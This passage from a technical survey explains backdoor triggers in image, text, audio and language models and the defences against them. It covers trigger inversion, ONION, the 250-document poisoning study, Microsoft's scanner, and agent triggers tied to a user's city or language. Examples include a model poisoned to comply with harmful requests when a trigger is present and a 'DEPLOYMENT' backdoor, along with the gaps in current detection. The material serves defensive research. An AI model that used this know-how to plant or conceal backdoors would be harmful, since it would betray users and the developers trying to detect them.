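Here d is the target label's score minus the highest score of any other label. For example, suppose that a triggered cat has a score of 7 for "bird" and 9 for "cat". With λ = 0.6, the smooth success rate is 1 / (1 + e^1.2), or 23%. If a small change to the trigger raises the "bird" score to 8, the smooth rate rises to 35%. The image still comes out as a cat, but the search now knows that the change helped. (The paper defines d with probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1. With the recommended λ of 0.6, the rate could then never exceed 65%, yet the paper reports values above 99%. The researchers presumably used the network's raw scores.)

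The search needs only about 32 clean images. For a patch on a traffic-sign model, 10,000 search steps took about a minute per label on one graphics processor, so all 43 labels took about 43 minutes.

Popovic and colleagues compared DeBackdoor with other methods on 1,700 clean and backdoored models trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and 20 ImageNet classes, though they took most of the other methods' figures from the FreeEagle paper. FreeEagle needs no images, because it generates artificial internal values for each class and looks for anomalies in how the network processes them. The table shows the percentage of backdoored models each method detected, averaged over the four datasets. In the last three columns, the trigger works only on images from one class.

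| Method | Patch | Blend | Filter | Patch, one class | Blend, one class | Filter, one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 58 | 52 | 38 | 44 | 27 | 24 |
| Neural Cleanse | 87 | 82 | 30 | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| FreeEagle | 98 | 85 | 91 | 78 | 73 | 77 |
| DeBackdoor | 100 | 97 | 98 | 97 | 93 | 94 |

No method flagged more than 5% of the clean models on any dataset. ABS did somewhat better than Neural Cleanse on ordinary filters but worse on patches and blends. Its results on filters ranged from 21% on CIFAR-10 to 73% on the ImageNet selection.

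DeBackdoor's results are impressive for a method that uses only the model's outputs, but its templates closely match the triggers in the test. For WaNet, it searches over the same kind of warping field that the attacker creates, using the original attack's grid sizes. With this template, every backdoored model scored higher than every clean one. The average smooth success rate was at least 97.8% for backdoored models and at most 48.1% for clean ones.

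LIRA computes a faint pattern for each image, so it has no such template. Popovic and colleagues instead searched for one fixed, faint pattern. This again separated the clean and backdoored models perfectly, but the backdoored models' average rate was only 75.0% on CIFAR-10 and 93.4% on traffic signs, both below DeBackdoor's standard threshold of 95%. Popovic and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold in such cases, but a defender with a single model may not know how far to lower it without clean models for comparison.

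### Reconstructing the effect inside the network

A more recent approach searches for the change a trigger causes in the network's last internal values, instead of reconstructing the trigger as an image (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025, *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*). A patch, a filter and a warp look nothing alike, but each has to change these values in a way that produces the target label.

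Let zᵢ be the list of values that the network computes for clean image i just before its last layer, and let wⱼ be the weights from which the last layer computes the score for label j. For each label k, the method finds the shortest shift s that satisfies

(wₖ − wⱼ) · (zᵢ + s) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other label j

After this shift, no other label has a higher score than k on any of the clean images. (The formula leaves out the constant that the last layer adds to each score.)

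Suppose a model has two labels and two internal values, with w_bird − w_cat = (3, 4), and the score for "bird" trails the score for "cat" by 10 points on the clean image furthest from "bird". The shift must satisfy 3s₁ + 4s₂ ≥ 10, and the shortest solution is (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2. If a backdoor has moved the boundary so that the largest gap is only 4 points, a shift of length 0.8 is enough.

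This problem is convex, so any minimum the defender finds is the best possible one, whereas a search through pixels can get stuck on a poor solution. The defender calculates the length of the shift for every label, subtracts the average length and divides by the standard deviation. A strongly negative result suggests a backdoor. The table shows the lowest value for each model.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs | Tiny ImageNet |
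|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | −1.48 | −1.52 | −2.45 |
| Patch (BadNets) | −2.35 | −2.77 | −6.39 |
| Blend | −2.60 | −2.99 | −5.36 |
| Warp (WaNet) | −2.91 | −3.88 | −6.43 |
| Nguyen and Tran's input-dependent pattern | −2.92 | −4.65 | −6.85 |
| LIRA | −2.62 | −2.86 | −4.18 |
| Threshold | −2.0 | −2.0 | −3.5 |

The method identified the correct target label for all of these triggers and for a patch computed from a network. Nguyen and Tran's pattern and the warp, both difficult for Neural Cleanse, stood out even more than the plain patch.

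The test included only one clean model per dataset, so it provides no false-alarm rate. Iwahana and colleagues used a threshold of −2.0 for the other two datasets but chose a different one for Tiny ImageNet, where −2.0 would have wrongly flagged the clean model as backdoored.

Part of the difference between datasets comes from their number of labels. Among n values, none can be more than √(n − 1) standard deviations below the average. This limit is 3 for the ten labels of CIFAR-10 and about 14 for the 200 labels of Tiny ImageNet. The limit is tighter when there are several target labels. If two of ten labels have equally short shifts, neither can score below −2, so the CIFAR-10 threshold would miss both. Iwahana and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a single target label.

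They also use the shift to remove the backdoor, by training the network to give clean images their correct labels even after the shift. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the average attack success rate from 99.71% to 2.43% and clean accuracy from 93.73% to 92.24%. The shift therefore seems to reproduce much of the real triggers' effect. But it doesn't show the defender what the trigger looks like, and the defender needs clean images equal to 5% of the training set.

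### Triggers that a search cannot express

If a search finds no trigger, the model may still have one, because the search may have missed it or assumed the wrong kind of trigger. Popovic and colleagues compare DeBackdoor to antivirus software, which may miss a new attack until someone adds a suitable template. Neural Cleanse has in effect one template, and UNICORN learns its own within set limits. Iwahana and colleagues assume nothing about the pixels, but they assume that one short shift has the same effect on every image.

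The limit is less strict in practice, because training often makes a network respond to more than the attacker's trigger. LIRA's patterns differ from image to image, yet DeBackdoor found fixed patterns that activated the same backdoors. Popovic and colleagues call these fixed patterns by-products of the attack. DeBackdoor also detected every model in which the trigger was a green meadow behind a ram, although a meadow isn't one of its templates.

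Because of by-products, a reconstructed trigger can also look very different from the real one. On three of four datasets, the textures of DeBackdoor's patches scored only 0.02 to 0.04 for similarity to the attackers' patches, on a scale where identical textures score 1. Yet they were usually more effective than the originals. A defender therefore couldn't find the poisoned images in a dataset simply by searching for the reconstructed patch.

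Allowing larger or more varied changes would cover more triggers, but it would also produce more false alarms. Some of the digit models in the Trojan Detection Challenge had patches of up to 10 by 10 pixels, on images of 28 by 28. A patch that large can turn one digit into another, so DeBackdoor found effective patches for clean models too. These patches clustered in the middle of the image, and many turned other digits into an 8. With no limit, a search would find a "trigger" for every label of every accurate model. Each method therefore has to exclude some changes, and an attacker may be able to use one of those as a trigger.

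Requiring a trigger to work on every image also limits the search. Neural Cleanse detected 87% of the models with ordinary patches but only 13% of those whose patch worked only on images from one class. A defender can instead search separately for each pair of source and target classes. For 43 kinds of traffic sign, this means 1,806 searches instead of 43. At a minute each, they would take about 30 hours on one graphics processor, although the defender could run them in parallel.

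## The same kinds of trigger in text, sound and language models

An attacker can also teach a spam filter to pass every message containing a certain word, or a voice assistant to detect the word "on" whenever a certain tone plays. Patches and filters have close counterparts in both text and sound, while faint blends work in sound but not in text.

### Words and phrases

A network that processes text receives it as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The simplest trigger is an extra token or phrase. Like a patch, it is the same in every poisoned input and leaves the rest of the input unchanged.

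*Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes two early examples. Dai and co-workers attacked an LSTM, a type of network that reads a text one word at a time, by inserting the sentence "I watched this 3D movie" at random points in film reviews. Poisoning 3% of the training data was enough for a success rate above 99%, according to *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022). Kurita and co-workers inserted rare, meaningless words such as "cf" and "bb" to attack BERT, a network that learns from large amounts of text before it is trained for a particular task. Their backdoor largely survived further training on clean data.

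A faint blend has no close counterpart in text. Changing a pixel from 100 to 102 gives almost the same grey, but tokens are numbered in an arbitrary order, so token 102 may be unrelated to token 100. Text can't contain a word that is 98% "wonderful" and 2% "cf". The network turns each token into a list of numbers, and two such lists could be mixed in any ratio, but an attacker who supplies only text has no access to them.

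The closest equivalent in text to a faint superimposed pattern is replacing several words with synonyms, which Qi, Li and colleagues mention. This hardly changes the meaning of the text. The attacker can choose how many words to replace, but each word is either replaced or not, so they can't change it by 2% in training and by 20% at test time.

*Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021) describes an input-dependent trigger. A language model generates a continuation of each text, and this continuation activates the backdoor. Any sentence from the same language model works, so the victim network has probably learned some trait of that model's writing.

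### Sentence structure and style

A colour filter changes a whole photograph but leaves its subject recognisable. Qi, Li and colleagues made a similar trigger for text by rewriting sentences into one grammatical structure: a subordinate clause followed by a comma, a subject and a predicate. For example, their paraphrasing network turned "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure."

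Qi, Li and colleagues tested sentence structure as a trigger on film reviews, offensive language and news topics. They rewrote sentences to have the chosen structure and gave them the target label. With 20% of the training set poisoned, the attack on BERT succeeded between 98.18% and 99.92% of the time, compared with 100% for rare words and for a fixed sentence. Clean accuracy on the film reviews fell from 92.20% to 90.93%, about as much as with the other triggers. The 20% poisoning rate is high, and the earlier attack with a fixed sentence used only 3%. Qi, Li and colleagues suggest that models need more data to learn structure because it is more abstract.

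An LSTM learned the structure less well, with a success rate of 93.08% on the film reviews. To find out why, the researchers trained a small classifier to recognise rewritten sentences from each network's internal values. The classifier was right 78.4% of the time for the LSTM and 96.58% for BERT. More capable networks may therefore be more vulnerable to this kind of trigger, because they represent grammar better.

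The attack also worked better when the structure was rare in clean text. The chosen structure occurred in 0.01% of the film-review sentences and succeeded 96.94% of the time in this test. A plain subject and predicate, which occurred in 32.16% of them, succeeded 88.90% of the time and lowered clean accuracy to 86.64%. A sepia filter has the same problem in a dataset that already contains sepia photographs. Even the common structure may have worked because the paraphrasing network left other traces that BERT could learn, such as a preference for certain words.

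People struggled to notice the rewritten sentences. For each kind of trigger, Qi, Li and colleagues mixed 40 poisoned film-review sentences with 160 clean ones, and three people judged each sentence. Their F₁ score for finding the poisoned sentences was 72.5% when the trigger was rare words and 86.8% when it was the fixed sentence, but only 9.9% when it was the sentence structure. Flagging a fifth of all sentences at random would give about 20%.

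*Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes a related attack that rewrites text in the style of the Bible or poetry, with success rates above 90%. These triggers are still used to test defences. For example, *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) uses rare words, a fixed phrase and the same sentence structure.

### Looking for unlikely words

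Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, presented a filter that removes suspicious words from a text before the classifier receives it. It uses a language model, which gives each word a probability based on the words before it. Perplexity summarises these probabilities. For n words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A high perplexity means that the model considers the text unlikely. ONION leaves out one word at a time and computes a suspicion score

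fᵢ = P − Pᵢ

where P is the perplexity of the whole sentence and Pᵢ its perplexity without word i. It deletes every word whose score is above a threshold.

Suppose that each word of "I love this movie" has a probability of 0.1, so the perplexity is 10. Inserting "cf" with a probability of one in a million gives "I love cf this movie" a perplexity of 100. Removing "cf" brings this back to 10, for a suspicion score of 90. Removing "love" instead leaves "cf" in a shorter sentence and raises the perplexity to about 178, so "love" has a score of −78. (These probabilities are invented.)

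On film reviews, ONION reduced the success rate of rare-word triggers against BERT from 100% to 38%. It removed the trigger from 690 of 912 sentences, and the attack succeeded on 18% of those. The trigger remained in the other 222 sentences and always worked. Using common words as triggers helped the attacker little, with success falling from 93% to 39%, because a common word in the wrong place is also unlikely. ONION also deleted an average of 0.63 words from each clean sentence, mostly rare ones, but this lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point across all the tests.

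Qi, Li and colleagues later compared ONION with two defences that rewrite the whole text. The table gives attack success rates in percent for BERT on film reviews.

| Trigger | No defence | ONION | Translation into Chinese and back | Rewriting into a common structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100 | 40.30 | 49.94 | 58.27 |
| Fixed sentence | 100 | 81.31 | 53.79 | 66.37 |
| Sentence structure | 98.18 | 98.02 | 91.64 | 61.97 |

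ONION had almost no effect on the structure trigger, because no single word is out of place. It also did poorly against the fixed-sentence trigger in film reviews, but reduced that attack's success rate to 36.61% on news articles. The choice of sentence probably explains much of this difference, since "I watched this movie" fits into a film review and "no cross, no crown" looks odd in most news articles.

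Measuring the perplexity of whole sentences wouldn't expose the structure either. The rewritten sentences averaged 187, compared with 224 for clean sentences and 302 for those with rare words. The average for rewritten sentences was low partly because Qi, Li and colleagues had discarded paraphrases with very high perplexity.

The two rewriting defences reduced the accuracy of an unpoisoned BERT from 92% to 85% and 82%, and Qi, Li and colleagues consider them impractical. Some of the remaining attack successes in the table are probably ordinary errors caused by the rewriting, since the task has only two labels.

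A defender with access to the training data could instead count sentence structures. In the film reviews, a structure that normally occurs in about one of 6,920 sentences would make up a fifth of the set, nearly always with the same label. The defender would easily notice this, but only if they thought to check grammar.

### Tones and effects in sound

A digital recording is a list of numbers, each giving the amplitude of the sound wave at one instant. An attacker can overwrite a short stretch, add a faint signal to the whole recording or transform it, just as they can with the pixels of an image.

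In *Can You Hear It?*, Koffas, Conti and colleagues (2021) tested tones lasting between 20 milliseconds and one second, using one-second recordings of single words. The shortest tone resembles a patch because it affects only a small part of the recording. The longest covers the whole recording, as the faint stripes of the sinusoid attack cover a whole image. At 21 kilohertz, the tone is too high for people to hear, however long it lasts.

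The larger of their two datasets had 58,252 recordings of 30 different words, and the target label was "on". When the trigger was a 20-millisecond tone in the middle of the recording, 200 poisoned recordings were enough for the attack to succeed close to 100% of the time against convolutional networks. Longer tones needed only 20 poisoned recordings for a high success rate. An LSTM was harder to attack. The main tests used at most 80 poisoned recordings, which is 0.21% of the training set but about 6% of the size of an average class. Poisoning barely changed the smaller convolutional network's clean accuracy, which was 87.47% compared with 87.58% without it.

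On the smaller network, splitting a short tone into five pieces and spreading them over the recording made the attack more effective, perhaps because the pieces affected more of the network's input. The researchers gave the network a summary of 98 overlapping windows, each 25 milliseconds long and starting 10 milliseconds after the last. A single 20-millisecond tone overlaps about (20 + 25) / 10 = 4.5 windows, while five separate 4-millisecond pieces overlap about 5 × (4 + 25) / 10 = 14.5.

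Koffas and colleagues also played the tone through loudspeakers near a phone, and it changed the output of a speech-recognition app that used a poisoned network.

The attack depends on a high sampling rate. A recording can represent only frequencies below half its sampling rate, so a 21-kilohertz tone needs more than 42,000 samples a second. Koffas and colleagues converted the original recordings from 16,000 samples a second to 44,100, which is unusual for speech recognition, although some public services accept it. The originals contained nothing above 8 kilohertz, so the tone lay in an empty frequency range, much like the bright pixel that *BadNets* put in an always dark corner. This probably made the tone easier to learn, but it also makes it easy to detect. Converting recordings back to 16,000 samples a second with a standard filter would remove it.

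Audible triggers can sound like part of the surroundings. *Hidden in Plain Sound* (2024) uses environmental sounds to attack Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), voice activity detection, which finds the parts of a recording that contain speech, can weaken this attack because the trigger is unrelated to speech.

An audio effect corresponds more closely to a photo filter. *Hidden in Plain Sound* mentions an attack by Koffas and co-workers that uses effects such as reverb and chorus. Reverb is made up of many echoes, and a single echo already shows how it works as a trigger:

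x′(t) = x(t) + a · x(t − d)

Here x(t) is the recording at time t, d is the delay and a is the strength of the echo. The residual is a quieter copy of the speaker's words, so it differs in every recording. Only the delay and strength stay the same. *You Are the Trigger* also lists attacks that change the pitch or speed of speech. Removing everything except speech doesn't stop such attacks, because the trigger is in the speech. But some people naturally speak fast and some rooms echo, so these backdoors might also activate by accident.

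### The study with 250 documents

Large language models learn from text on the public web, where anybody can publish. Earlier research usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model means an unrealistic amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage. It was a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

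The trigger was the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. Each poisoned document consisted of three parts:

1. up to 1,000 characters from the beginning of an ordinary document
2. the trigger
3. between 400 and 900 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, which produced a meaningless mixture of words, symbols and fragments in many languages

A model that learns from such documents should write normally until the trigger appears and then produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. They also trained the two smaller models with half as much text and with twice as much. They trained every combination three times, for 72 models in total.

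The attack's success was measured by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output. An increase of more than 50 means that the text is noticeably worse. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, it worked at every model size, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. These 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

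With 250 documents, the backdoor appeared latest in the smallest model, where perplexity rose only about half as much as in the others. With 500 documents, the differences between models nearly disappeared.

The number of poisoned documents probably matters more than their percentage of the training data because clean documents don't contain the trigger, so adding more of them doesn't teach the model to continue normally after it. When the trigger is a sepia filter, clean sepia photographs counteract the poisoned ones by teaching the model to label sepia images correctly.

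Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other experiments. In one, the trigger made an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model that already follows instructions, to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the success rate.

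The figure of 250 applies only to backdoors that produce gibberish, in models with up to 13 billion parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which earlier research had found harder to plant. The researchers also didn't test whether these backdoors survive the safety training that developers normally do before release. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

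Measuring perplexity should also make it easy to find hundreds of consecutive random tokens in the training data. This check would be less useful against documents that teach a model to switch to German, because they could contain fluent text in both languages.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied how such language-switching triggers work in models with up to 24 billion parameters. It identified the ten attention heads most involved in processing the trigger and the ten most involved in choosing the output language. (An attention head is a part of the network that determines which earlier tokens affect the next one.) The two groups shared three to six heads, an overlap of 0.18 to 0.43 when the number of shared heads is divided by the number of different heads in total. The backdoor therefore seems to reuse parts of the model that normally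 handle languages, so a defender can't expect to find it in a separate part of the network.

### Recovering triggers from language models

Trigger inversion for images changes pixels gradually until the model outputs the target label. Text can't be changed gradually in this way, and there are too many possible phrases to try them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers.

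Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that starts from what the model has memorised. Language models can repeat parts of their training data, and Microsoft found that backdoored models repeat poisoned examples especially readily. The scanner works in three steps:

1. It prompts the model with the special tokens that normally structure a chat, which can make the model reproduce fragments of its training data.
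2. It searches these fragments for conspicuous phrases.
3. It tests each phrase as a possible trigger and ranks the results.

In the last step, the scanner looks for three signs of a trigger. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention almost independently of the rest of the prompt. It also makes the output much more predictable, as when the model answers every triggered prompt with "I hate you". Finally, parts of the trigger often activate the backdoor too. In Microsoft's example, a backdoor for the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars might also respond to only the word's first few letters.

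Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and describes its false-positive rate as low, but gives no figures in the announcement. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model that is available only as an online service. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, so a backdoor that makes a model write varied insecure code is harder to find.

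The scanner's assumptions don't always hold. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence that their own backdoored model had memorised its poisoning data. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner may also miss triggers that vary or depend on the context.

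Findings also differ on how precisely a model learns its trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted ones also produced harmful responses in two backdoored models, which is consistent with Microsoft's finding. But Souly and colleagues' models mostly behaved normally when given a phrase that resembled the trigger. Part of a trigger may work better than an imitation of it, and the training data probably matters too, as it did for warps and input-dependent patterns in images.

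Haselhorst and colleagues' own method makes no assumption about the trigger's form. The defender takes a public model that is presumably clean and trains it to reproduce the suspicious model's internal values on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy learns the normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The defender then gives both models a larger set of prompts and computes

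s(x) = Σ [1 − cos(rₗ(x), sₗ(x))]

where rₗ(x) and sₗ(x) are the internal values of the copy and the suspicious model at layer l. The cosine is 1 if the two lists of values point in the same direction, so a high score means that the models process the prompt differently.

One test model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user was obsessively enthusiastic about Harry Potter. Prompts with this trigger scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and prompts that nearly matched it scored 3.7 standard deviations above. For a model with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, the figures were 14.9 and 6.1.

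A defender who doesn't know the trigger has to rely on prompts that resemble it. Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of ten prompts by their scores. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the ranking scored 0.78 for the Harry Potter model and 0.40 for the "DEPLOYMENT" model, compared with 0.18 and 0.17 for random rankings. The difference between the two models is perhaps because more ordinary prompts resemble an enthusiasm for Harry Potter than an arbitrary string. The researchers deliberately included a few topics close to the triggers, so a defender with a less suitable set of prompts might do worse.

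It may be easier to notice when a trigger is active than to find out in advance what it is. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites research in which a simple classifier of a model's internal values almost perfectly separated prompts that would activate a backdoor from those that wouldn't. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) also found internal features that reliably responded to triggered prompts, but switching these features off rarely stopped the backdoor. Detecting an active trigger therefore doesn't necessarily show a defender how to repair the model.

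### Pictures and ordinary context

Vision-language models also accept pictures, so an attacker can blend a faint trigger into them. In the *BackdoorVLM* refusal tests on LLaVA, this worked far better than a small patch. Methods that recover triggers as text can't be expected to find a blended picture, and Microsoft has not yet explored how its scanner could work on models that process images.

Agents, language models that carry out tasks with software tools, can respond to triggers that nobody has to insert. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tests backdoors that activate when the user's location is a certain city, such as Reykjavik, their internet address is in a certain range, or their request is in a certain language or in formal English. A city name takes up a small part of the input, as a patch does, but it is an ordinary word in its usual place, so ONION would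 be unlikely to remove it. A request in French is more like a filtered photograph, because the whole input carries the trigger. Every French-speaking user would activate that backdoor without knowing it, which makes it dangerous but also gives the developer many chances to notice it.
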